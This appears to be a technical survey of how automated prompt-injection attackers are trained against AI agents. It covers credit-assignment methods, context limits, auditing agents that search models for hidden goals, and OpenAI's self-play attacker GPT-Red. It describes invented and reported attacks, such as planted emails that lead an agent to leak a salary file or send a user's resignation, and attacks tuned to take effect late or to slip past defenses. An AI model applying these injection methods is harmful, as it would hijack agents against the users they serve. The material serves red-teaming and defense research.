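In the example, the baseline reduces the required number of episodes only from about 9,000 to 8,500. If the attack succeeded 94% of the time instead of 6%, the same baseline would reduce the variance by a factor of about 17. So a baseline helps least when the attacker rarely succeeds, and the factor $T$ remains in either case. The group average in GRPO is a baseline of this type.

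A value estimate can remove the factor $T$. A second model, called a critic, predicts the chance of success from what has happened so far, and each message gets credit for the change in that prediction. In the example, a perfect critic would predict a 6% chance of success before the decisive message and 10% or 2% after it. Its prediction would not change at the other 59 messages. The credit would be $+0.04$ for A and $-0.04$ for B, and multiplying by $\psi_m$ gives exactly 0.02 in every episode, so one episode would be enough.

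Real critics have to learn from the same rare successes as the attacker, and a wrong prediction pushes the attacker in a wrong direction. Generalized Advantage Estimation, a standard method, lets the tester choose how far to trust the critic. With no rewards before the end and no discounting, it computes

$$\delta_k = V(z_{k+1}) - V(z_k), \qquad \hat{A}_k = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{k+l}$$

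where the real outcome replaces the critic's prediction after the last step. With $\lambda = 0$, each message gets only the immediate change in the prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(z_k)$, the real outcome minus a baseline, which brings most of the noise back. Values in between trade errors in the critic against noise in the outcome.

### Comparing actions taken from the same situation

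Researchers who train agents for ordinary tasks have developed several ways to assign credit without a critic. Most of these methods build on GRPO, which gives every action in a rollout the same advantage.

GiGPO also compares individual steps. Suppose five of eight rollouts on a shopping task reach the same product page. GiGPO groups the actions taken from that page and compares what followed each one. It discounts the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every remaining step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an action that led to success three steps later scores 0.86, one that led to it ten steps later scores 0.60, and one that led to failure scores 0. Actions that score above the group's average become more likely.

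The usual tests are ALFWorld, text-based household tasks of at most 50 steps each, and WebShop, a simulated store where the agent gets 15 steps in the standard setup. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO succeeded on 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO on 90.8%. On WebShop, the success rates were 66.1% for GRPO and 75.2% for GiGPO.

The comparison's reliability depends on how closely the rollouts' situations match. Two rollouts may show the same page after different histories, for example with different items already in the basket. Starting several continuations from one saved point makes the match exact, as *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did. For an attacker in a dialogue, accidental matches will be rare after the opening message, because its situation includes everything both sides have written.

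### Mixing credit for the episode and the step

Credit for the whole episode is coarse, and credit from a small group of matching steps is noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines the two in proportions that vary from step to step:

$$A_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,A^{\text{episode}}_t + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

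Here $\lambda_t$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the previous formula. $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was according to its own token probabilities, relative to the average response in that episode. An average response has $c_t = 1$ and gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison. A response with $c_t = 2$ gets all of its credit from that comparison. More surprising responses get more of their credit this way because a model is usually less certain when it has several distinct actions to choose from, and the outcome is more likely to depend on such a choice. Uncertainty over wording alone also raises $c_t$, so it is only a proxy for whether the agent faced such a choice.

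On ALFWorld, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, episode credit alone gave a success rate of 85.94%, step credit alone 84.60%, the best fixed mixture of the two 93.05%, and GACA 96.88%. Shuffling the values of $c_t$ among the steps of each episode cut the rate to 88.54%, below the fixed mixtures with a similar average weight. Giving the wrong steps extra weight was therefore worse than treating all steps alike. The calculation takes 0.09 seconds of a training iteration of about 372 seconds.

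The 96.88% probably overstates the method's performance a little. It comes from the checkpoint with the highest validation score in a single training run. That run scored 92.19% halfway through and 96.09% at the end. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint partly selects for luck, as does choosing the best of many attack texts.

### Judging actions in hindsight

HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced, goes back over an episode after it has ended. It puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures how probable each recorded action is given that outcome. If $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is this score, averaged over the tokens of the action, the weight on the action is

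$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

If an episode has four actions scoring 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing each score by the average of 0.3 gives weights of 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. HCAPO limits extreme weights and multiplies each weight by the discounted reward. It then standardizes the result and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful episodes it discards negative corrections, so a useless action keeps its ordinary credit while an important one gets more.

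On the seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. Spreading credit to neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%.

The theory behind the method compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. The formula above uses an average over the other actions in the episode in place of the probability without that knowledge. An action that was highly probable all along can therefore get a large weight even if knowing the outcome did not change its probability. Zhang objects more broadly that knowing how an episode ended is not enough to tell luck from contribution. The model's judgment is a guess about what would have happened, and checking it requires restoring the earlier state and trying a different action.

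For an attacker with no successes, the method adds nothing, because every weighted reward is zero.

### Citations checked against other rollouts

Web research agents can fill their context before they finish, and then have to summarize what they found. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to assign credit. In its summary, the agent cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and the training method treats each citation as a claim that the turn mattered.

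A model rewarded for its own citations could learn to cite everything. Self-Credit therefore looks for similar turns in other rollouts of the same question, for example searches that returned mostly the same documents. It multiplies the advantage of a cited turn by a weight that depends on what it finds:

- In a successful rollout, the weight is largest if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cited a matching turn.
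- It falls back to 1, which means no extra credit, if a failed rollout cited one too. Other cited turns in successful rollouts get a moderate bonus.
- In a failed rollout, the method can strengthen the penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cited a matching turn. This extra penalty shrinks as training goes on.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of multi-step search questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training methods by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had 83 questions, so these gains were about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 points on xBench-DeepSearch, which test research on the live web.

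Self-Credit assumes that the turns in a rollout contribute independently to the outcome. That is plausible for separate searches, but less so for an attack in which an early message achieves nothing by itself and only makes a later request look normal.

### Learned rewards for each step

Other methods train a model to score every step. Zhang describes several that differ in where the scores come from:

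- AgentPRM trains a critic on recorded episodes, using the change in predicted value described above. The alternative is to estimate each step's value by running many continuations from it, which means repeating real tool calls. In tests on tool use, coding and web navigation, AgentPRM was eight times as sample-efficient.
- SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer and the rest of the episode.
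- SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and credits each step with $p_t - p_{t-1}$.
- iStar compares successful and failed episodes and derives step rewards from how training on those pairs changes the model's own probabilities.

The SPA-RL credits add up to the final progress minus the initial progress. If the progress values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, the four steps earn 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6, for a total of 0.9. An attacker therefore can't collect unlimited reward by repeatedly making partial progress and losing it, as it could if every advance earned a bonus and setbacks carried no penalty.

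The SWEET-RL idea suits a tester especially well. During training, a developer can see the files, the planted material and the target's internal reasoning, none of which a real attacker would see. A critic could use all of this to judge the attacker's messages, while the attacker being trained would see only what a real one would.

### How long were the test episodes?

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the two most common tests. The GRPO figures in the later papers come from the same source, so the first row is a shared baseline. The other rows come from separate studies with different amounts of training, so small differences between them mean little.

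| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld, up to 50 steps | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole episode | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Matching observations | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | Hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Paired advantages (Du and colleagues) | Restarts from one point | 96.1% | 82.6% |
| GACA | Mixture of episode and step | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Finer credit clearly helped on these tasks, but ALFWorld scores are now too close to the ceiling to show much further improvement. The tasks were also fairly easy to start on, since Du and colleagues list a 14.8% success rate on ALFWorld for the untrained model. If that rate held for every task, about 72% of groups of eight would be informative, compared with less than 1% for an attacker that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

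Zhang surveyed work up to April 2026, later adding papers up to July, and observed that researchers had tested credit-assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. Real coding agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup with real software problems, agents averaged about 64 turns. ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps, but Zhang puts its typical episodes at 5 to 20 turns.

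The methods may not work as well on episodes that long. Exact matches between rollouts become less likely as histories diverge, and a critic can make errors at more steps. Zhang expects that very long episodes will need several levels of planning, each with its own credit, instead of the two that are common now. The survey also finds no systematic answer to whether a tester with a fixed budget should run more episodes with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precision becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer. The variance calculation supports this when few steps matter, because the number of episodes needed with crude credit then grows in proportion to $T$.

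### What attackers have taken over

*There are Levels to It* applies a two-level method to attacks in dialogue. A high-level policy chooses a guide for the next message, such as a persona or a type of follow-up question, based on the conversation so far. A low-level policy then writes the message token by token. Each level has its own critic, so the method can evaluate the strategy separately from the wording.

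The high-level critic estimates

$$Q(z_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(y_t) - H(u_t) + \gamma\,V(z_{t+1})\right]$$

where $g_t$ is the guide, $u_t$ the attacker's message, $y_t$ the target's reply and $H$ the probability that a safety classifier assigns to "unsafe". The attacker earns more when it draws a harmful reply from a harmless-looking message. The term $V(z_{t+1})$ stands for what the conversation may still yield, so a message can earn credit for preparing a later success. Methods that score only the next reply miss this.

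At the low level, the simplest version of the reward is the change in score when one token is removed from the message and the target's reply is kept fixed. This measures how the classifier rates the edited exchange, but the target might have answered the edited message differently. Gradients on a frozen transcript have the same weakness.

*There are Levels to It* reports stronger attacks than earlier methods, but in a setting where credit is easier to assign than in an agent episode. A classifier can score every reply in a harmful conversation, so the attacker gets a reward at every turn. An office agent may make 40 ordinary-looking tool calls before it sends a file to a stranger, and a classifier that reads them one at a time would find little to score. The critic would then have to assign credit across all 40 steps based on a single result.

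*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) deals with timing more directly. The system trains a defense and includes an attacker that searches for texts the current defense still misses. The attacker plants one text per episode and chooses the turn at which the agent will read it. Its search tree branches first on the insertion turn, then on the attack method, then on the exact text. After each episode, the system updates the success count of every choice on the path that led to the text. It therefore assigns credit only to the parts of the attacker's decision and doesn't need to assign any to the agent's own steps.

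The system also records the turn at which the agent first departs from the user's task. Latency is that turn minus the insertion turn, and dividing it by the length of the longer of two runs, one clean and one attacked, gives a number $\tilde{\Lambda}$ between 0 and 1. The search chooses among branches by

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{visits}} \times \tilde{\Lambda} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{visits to parent})}{\text{visits}}}$$

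The first term favors attacks that take effect late. In 12-turn episodes, a branch that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts with a delay of six turns scores $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, while one that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts with a delay of one turn scores $0.8 \times 0.083 = 0.07$. This suits a search for attacks that a defense notices too late, but a tester who wants the highest success rate would have to drop the latency factor. The second term favors branches that the search has seldom tried. A branch without any successes has only this term, so the search gets no guidance from it.

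Attacks that take effect late in an episode are worth searching for. The researchers rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand to fit the planted goal into a plausible workflow, so that the agent left its task only after several reasonable tool calls. They kept the goal, the position of the text and the target tool the same. Success rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another defense, TSGuard. The rewriting changed both the wording and the delay, so the increase can't be attributed to the delay alone. Training against the evolving attacks then cut the average attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, but this measures the defense and is only weak evidence of how well the search assigned credit.

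### Scoring whole episodes with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the division of credit altogether. Instead of asking which message mattered, the tester makes many slightly different copies of the attacker by adding random numbers to its weights. Each copy plays a whole episode, and the tester moves the weights toward the copies that did well. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the random change for copy $i$ and $\sigma$ its size, the update follows

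$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The estimate does not sum over steps, so irrelevant messages add no noise. In the 60-turn example, the tester could run half the episodes with the parameter raised by 1 and half with it lowered by 1. The success rates would be about 7.8% and 4.2%. Measuring the difference with a standard error of half its size takes about 660 episodes regardless of the number of turns, compared with 9,000 for the basic policy gradient. Each copy also behaves consistently throughout an episode, which helps when success depends more on a habit, such as patience, than on any one message. The method needs no backward pass through the attacker, which saves memory.

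The example has only one parameter, which is the best case. An attacker model has billions, and a tester who changes all of them at once can't tell from one score which changes helped. The update is a weighted sum of $N$ random directions, so it can only follow the part of the true gradient that lies in their span. Even without noise in the scores, that part contains on average a fraction $N/d$ of the gradient's squared length, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For 1,000 episodes and four billion parameters, that is 0.000025%. Restricting the changes to a small added component with 10,000 parameters raises the fraction to 10%, but limits what the attacker can learn.

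The fraction can understate how well the method works. If most changes to the weights barely affect behavior, the wasted movement does little damage and the tester can take larger steps. But the changes must then be large enough to alter what the attacker writes without turning its messages into nonsense.

Evolution strategies also discard everything that happened inside the episode. An episode of 60 steps and 200,000 tokens yields a single 0 or 1, even if the log records exactly where the agent turned back. If all 1,000 copies fail, the weights do not change. *T-MAP* recovers some of the information inside an episode with its statistics on tool transitions.

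## How much of an episode can the attacker model use?

The log of a failed attempt may show where the attack went wrong, but in an automated search the attacker model has to read it. A few long episodes are enough to fill the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

### Several transcripts against one

The target agent needs room for a single episode, which for the office agent comes to 200,000 tokens by the last step. An attacker that learns from earlier attempts needs room for its own instructions, its reasoning so far and a transcript of what the target did each time. One transcript is rarely enough, because the attacker learns most by comparing runs that worked with runs that didn't. If $B$ is the space for instructions and reasoning, $K$ the number of past attempts and $L$ the length of a transcript, the attacker needs

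$$C = B + K L$$

Eight past attempts take up $8 \times 200{,}000 = 1.6$ million tokens before the attacker has written anything.

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. At most 922,000 of those tokens can be input, which is enough for at most four office-agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens each, with 122,000 tokens left for everything else. claudefa.st's *Claude Opus 5* lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's model. More episodes fit if they are shorter. Zhang cites a coding setup that averaged about 131,000 tokens per episode, and six of those would fit in GPT-6 Astra. But a search of 300 attempts, the size *T-MAP* used, would produce 60 million tokens of office-agent transcripts, about 65 times the input limit.

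The transcripts must fit into the attacker model's context window, and the model must be able to find and combine the relevant details in them. A tester who wants to train the attacker on such inputs must also be able to afford the training.

### Finding a detail and comparing many

In the usual test of long-context retrieval, a model has to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. Results near one million tokens have improved a lot, though unevenly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next version, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%, according to the technology site All Things How. OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. If other tests confirm that figure, the best models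 no longer have much trouble finding a known item.

An attacker model usually has to work out what the successful runs had in common by combining details from several transcripts, without being told which details matter. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models at lengths up to 200,000 tokens, the size of one office episode. Their accuracy was on average 23.9 percentage points lower at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and it fell most on questions that required combining several documents. One Qwen coding model's accuracy on those questions fell from 93% to 61%.

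*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at input lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. Each score averages a model's results over all lengths up to a limit. Raising the limit from 128,000 to one million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 remained excellent at learning from examples in its prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. The researchers cut the middle out of any text longer than a model's window, so part of this decline reflects missing text rather than poor use of a long input.

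Difficulty matters as well as length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), frontier models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simpler tasks, but their results fell sharply as the questions got harder. Most of these models have newer versions, which may do better.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an attacker's job. It asks models questions about logs of episodes in which an agent tries to identify a hidden item, using search tools and feedback on its guesses. At one million tokens, the average score was below 40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 30 for GPT-4.1, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. When the task was to identify the item by combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% of the questions right on shorter logs with familiar names.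 Nearly every model scored close to zero on this task when the researchers replaced the names with codes so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

Models also had more trouble following the state of the game when the log had many short turns, and more trouble finding details in tool results when it had fewer turns with long results. An office agent's log has both problems because it contains 60 tool calls and some very long results.

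### The price of reading

OpenAI charges 10 dollars per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so reading one office-agent transcript costs 2 dollars, the same as running the episode. Above 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles for the entire request. Reading four transcripts together therefore costs 16 dollars, twice the cost of running the four episodes. An attacker that reread the latest four transcripts before each of 300 attempts would spend about 4,800 dollars on reading, compared with 600 dollars on episodes.

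Caching lets a later request reuse text the model has already processed, which cuts the input price by 90%. But the reused text has to come at the start of the prompt and stay the same. An attacker that drops its oldest transcript to make room for a new one changes the start of the prompt and loses most of the benefit.

Training is harder still. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so an outside tester would have to train a different model. Google Research notes that the computation most language models need grows with the square of the input length. The squared growth comes from attention, so an input 40 times as long, such as 800,000 tokens instead of 20,000, requires 1,600 times as much computation for attention.

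PISmith needed about 15,000 attempts. If each attempt included four office transcripts as input, the attacker would have to process 12 billion input tokens, or 800 million if it processed the transcripts only once for each group of 15 attempts. The backward pass would also need far more memory. PISmith avoided this because its attacker generated text without past transcripts as input and learned only from the rewards. How much of an episode to show a trained attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, therefore depends partly on the compute and memory required.

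### Excerpts and summaries

Cutting out steps is the way to shorten a transcript that takes the least compute. A program could keep only the steps around the planted text and the last few steps, perhaps 10,000 tokens per attempt, so that eight attempts take up 80,000. The attacker then sees how the agent first reacted and how the episode ended, but nothing in between. TAP's evaluator used an even smaller excerpt, the agent's first response.

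Another option is to divide the whole transcript among several models. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that, for long texts in general, information gets lost as it passes from one model to the next, and the cuts separate passages that depend on each other. If the agent reads a rule in one part and obeys it in another, the models reading those parts miss the connection.

Summaries cover the whole episode in much less detail. In a test of OpenAI's models, Anthropic had an agent produce thousands of long simulated interactions, then assessed them using summaries written by Claude and some manual reading. At 2,000 tokens per summary, 300 office episodes would total only 600,000 tokens. But each summary would leave out 99% of the transcript, and the summarizer has to decide what matters.

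An invented case shows how this can mislead an attacker. A tester wants to know whether a planted email can get the office agent to send a salary file to an outside address. The tester runs the same text eight times. In six runs, the agent opens the staff handbook at step 6 and reads that salary data may leave the company only with approval. At step 52, it stops and asks the user for permission. In the other two runs, it never opens the handbook, and it sends the file.

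A summary of a failed run might record that the agent read the email, found the salary file and asked for permission before sending it. The summary leaves out the line in the handbook because it came 46 steps earlier and looked like background. Eight such summaries show the attacker that the text worked twice and failed at the last step the other six times. The attacker will probably rewrite the request, even though the wording didn't cause the failures.

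The full transcripts show that all six runs with the handbook failed and both runs without it succeeded. If the handbook made no difference, the two successes would both fall on the runs without it only one time in 28. This doesn't prove that the handbook matters, but the attacker can use it to decide what to test next, and the developer can learn from it that one line in a handbook may be preventing a leak.

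If the program compresses the history at step 20, the summary can't account for what happens at step 52. If the program waits until the episode ends, the model writing the summary can look for the cause of what happened, but it has to find one line in 200,000 tokens with nothing to indicate which line matters. An instruction to list every document the agent opened would have kept the handbook in the summary, but it wouldn't preserve details of other kinds.

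Even a full transcript can omit the cause of an outcome. Zhang constructs an example in which two environments produce identical logs, although the same action helps in one and hurts in the other. This could happen to the office agent if a mail server silently held certain messages. The attacker would see the same tool calls and replies whether or not the message got through.

### Searchable files and notes

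The tester can also keep the complete transcripts in files and let the attacker search them. A developer's blog post, Understanding Data's *Don't Let the Model Read the File*, describes an agent that diagnoses another agent's mistakes this way. The agent never loads the whole transcript, and each tool returns at most about six kilobytes, or perhaps 1,500 tokens. Reading a full office transcript in pieces of that size would take more than 130 queries, so the agent has to choose what to look for.

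The files are complete, but the attacker sees only what its queries return. In the salary case, a search for "approval" would find the line in the handbook, but the attacker would first have to suspect that a rule was involved. A search for the name of the salary file might miss that line.

Fang and colleagues tested automatic versions of this idea by adding four memory or retrieval systems to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. At most log lengths, the model did better reading the log directly. One system had a small lead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the logs grew. The researchers suspect that the systems handled structured tool results badly and lost clues needed for the final answer. These systems compressed the log or selected passages automatically, so an attacker that writes its own queries and can return to the original log might do better.

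Notes on an episode are shorter than the full transcript and easier to carry from one attempt to the next. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a team of agents that investigates security alerts, where the full message history would fill the context window. According to a summary by ZenML, the agents instead share a working journal, a timeline of events and a review that rates how credible each finding is. An attacker could keep similar notes on which approaches it has tried and where each one failed.

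Such notes leave out most of the evidence behind their conclusions. If the attacker writes after one unlucky run that the agent distrusts requests about money, the attacker may avoid such requests for the next hundred attempts. A credibility rating reduces this risk if the attacker lowers it when later runs contradict the note, but that requires trying the rejected approach again.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

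An experiment at Anthropic shows how a long search can go wrong even when the target only chats. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) gave an automated investigator a model that Anthropic had trained to have a goal and keep it secret. The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. In reading-group notes on the paper, Boyer (2025) explains that the model had 53 strange habits, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and that the investigator also had to find their common cause. Each run took three to eight hours.

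A single investigator solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which continued from there. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Running many investigators both relieves the context limit and widens the search, so we can't tell from the two success rates how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic reports that its agents had trouble keeping track of long investigations, and Boyer adds that they often failed to page through long tool results. A new investigator starts with an empty context window, which helps with both problems. It also starts without the old hypothesis and may begin somewhere else by chance.

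More attempts could account for the whole increase. According to Boyer, the second agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had a 13% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was right would be

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$$

The pooled search succeeded much less often than that. If the reports came from runs like the single ones, the second agent must often have received the right answer and not chosen it. Pooling also loses information, because the second agent received the conclusions without the full investigations behind them.

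A fairer test would compare the pooled search with one investigator that had ten times as long, and with one that regularly cleared its context window but kept its notes. The main problem was probably context if clearing the window helped a lot, or fixation if only new starts without notes helped. Anthropic also developed and tested its agents on the same game, so the success rates may overstate how well they would do on other targets. Its later collection, AuditBench, offers more variety, with 56 models that have implanted hidden behaviors.

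Another of Anthropic's agents searched broadly from the start. It held two conversations for each of 255 opening ideas, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning of these 510 conversations. The agent found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person still had to review the transcripts and so did much of the reading in place of the attacker. Such a filter also discards any failure that looks harmless in the conversation.

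### What larger windows and compaction have relieved

The context window no longer limits an attacker model that works with one or two office episodes. An attacker built on GPT-6 Astra can read a whole transcript, look up exact tool results and compare the transcript with a few others. Excerpts are now used more often to save money than because the full transcript would not fit.

Compaction lets the attacker continue past the context window's limit by replacing older material with a summary before the window fills. The Decoder reports that Anthropic introduced such a feature with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model in OpenAI's Codex can instead keep notes from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress its earlier work repeatedly.

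How a program manages context can greatly affect a model's score. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard program and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. The second program also cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Because it made both changes at once, the gain can't be credited to compaction alone.

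Lost information is also easier to recover in a puzzle than in an attack search. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents that lost early material when it no longer fit in the context window called their tools again to recover it. An attacker that has lost a detail of a past episode can't recover it by running the episode again, because the new run may go differently. Recovery requires the tester to keep the original transcript and the attacker to detect that its summary is missing something.

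Larger windows also let the target agent work longer. If the office agent's episodes grow to 900,000 tokens, an attacker with the same window as GPT-6 Astra can read only one at a time, and eight past attempts will total 7.2 million tokens.

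## How far have trained attackers got on long episodes?

Since late 2025, trained attackers have succeeded far more often than the difficulties described so far would suggest. OpenAI has the largest ones and has tested them mainly on its own models. Other researchers have trained smaller attackers and tested them on some of the same models, so part of the evidence is independent of OpenAI.

### Harmful workflows of a hundred steps

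The strongest claim about length comes from OpenAI. In December 2025, it described an attacker model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against Atlas, a browser agent that reads web pages and clicks and types as its user would. Earlier automated attacks had mostly made an agent write a chosen phrase or make a single unintended tool call. OpenAI said its attacker could steer Atlas through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also said the attacker used some strategies that its human testers had not come up with.

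OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning partly because these workflows are long. An attack that ends in a bank transfer takes many steps, so successes are rare and come late in the episode. The policy gradient can use such a signal once some attempts succeed, but OpenAI did not say how often early attempts succeeded.

The company published no success rates for the Atlas attacker, overall or by episode length. In its one worked example, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The failure is serious, but writing and sending one letter probably takes only a handful of steps.

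The hundreds of steps are also the target's steps, not the attacker's. The attacker writes one text, and an agent that mistakes it for part of its task then applies its own planning and tool skills to the attacker's goal. Suppose the agent accepts the text 20% of the time and gets each later step right 99.5% of the time. A 100-step workflow then succeeds with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.995^{100} \approx 12\%$$

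and a ten-step workflow with probability 19%. Ten times as many steps cost the attacker only a little over a third of its success. But if the agent has a 5% chance of noticing the problem and stopping at each step, the 100-step workflow succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. Without success rates by episode length, it is impossible to tell which case Atlas resembles.

### Trying an attack before committing to it

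While it was still reasoning, the Atlas attacker could send a draft of its text to a simulator, which ran the target agent as if it had come across the text. The simulator returned the agent's full reasoning and actions, and the attacker could revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version. Unlike a score of 0, a transcript can show why the agent rejected an instruction, not just that the attack failed.

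GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, works in a similar way. It keeps its drafts as files. One of its tools inserts a draft at a fixed place in the target's episode and samples what the target does. According to OpenAI's paper, the attacker sometimes gets the target's complete transcript and often gets the probabilities of the tokens in it. Judge models can also give feedback.

The probabilities help when every attempt fails. If a new draft raises the chance that the target starts a harmful tool call from 0.01% to 1%, a few sampled runs will almost certainly miss the improvement, but the probabilities can reveal it. They are still only a surrogate objective.

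OpenAI tested how much the repeated queries help, using a prompted model as the attacker. The attacker had to make a target model break an instruction in its system prompt. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could see earlier results than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. A query in such a test typically takes one reply, so it requires far less compute than an agent episode.

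GPT-Red can also write programs that run many queries at once. In one published example, it tried five versions of a text five times each on a simple classification task. Four versions caused the wrong answer every time, and the fifth did so once. The program printed only the totals, so the 25 replies took up almost none of GPT-Red's context window. Five successes out of five are reasonable evidence that a text works more than half the time, since one that works half the time would succeed in all five runs only 3% of the time. With the office agent, the same 25 runs would cost $50 and take about eight machine-hours.

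An outsider usually can't see this much. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning, and it counts its attacker's access to that reasoning as an advantage over real adversaries. Chen and colleagues point out that an outside attacker may be able to detect whether the planted action took place, but that a reward based on whether the agent also finished the user's task requires a stronger assumption, one that suits developers' own tests. A success with this kind of access proves that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider would find it.

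### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls the target models defenders. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and one defender from a varied population.
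2. It picks an insertion point, usually a tool call, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
4. Automated checks look for attacks that change something a real outsider couldn't change. Such attacks earn a reward of 0.
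5. The program puts the submitted text at the insertion point and resumes the defender from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that an attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies. An attacker facing many defenders with different strengths had to find out what each one was vulnerable to. OpenAI also trained an attacker against each of nine fixed defenders and tried the resulting attacks on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to the defender it trained against. *PIPETTE*, a 2026 paper on prompt-injection training, reports that recent trained attackers use penalties or bonuses based on differences in surface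 text to reduce repetition. That may produce new wording for the same underlying trick.

Self-play also adjusts the difficulty. In smaller experiments on conflicting instructions, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist the current attack, then rose again when the attacker found a new one. If the rate stays near 30%, about 94% of groups of eight attempts are informative. OpenAI also tried training only the attacker, which then did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others.

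### Which difficulties the design reduces

The table lists the difficulties from the earlier sections and the parts of GPT-Red's design that help with each.

| Difficulty | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient through the episode | Training differentiates only the attacker; token probabilities give a finer signal | The probabilities can rise without a completed attack |
| Randomness | Repeated queries and a shared starting history | The target's behavior after the insertion still varies |
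| Rare success | A strong initial attacker, older defenders and self-play | A goal that no attempt achieves gives no reward |
| Credit assignment | One submitted text earns the reward | The attacker makes many decisions while drafting |
| Limited context | A narrow view of the episode, drafts in files, tests run by programs | Full transcripts still take up space |

Resuming the target from the insertion point saves the most when the attack comes late in the episode. If the office agent reads the planted text at step 40 of 60, a test has to run only the last 20 steps. If every step costs the same, the test costs about 67 cents instead of 2 dollars. Every draft also starts from the same history, so luck in the first 40 steps can't make one draft look better than another. The saved history stays valid because the agent produced it before reading any of the drafts.

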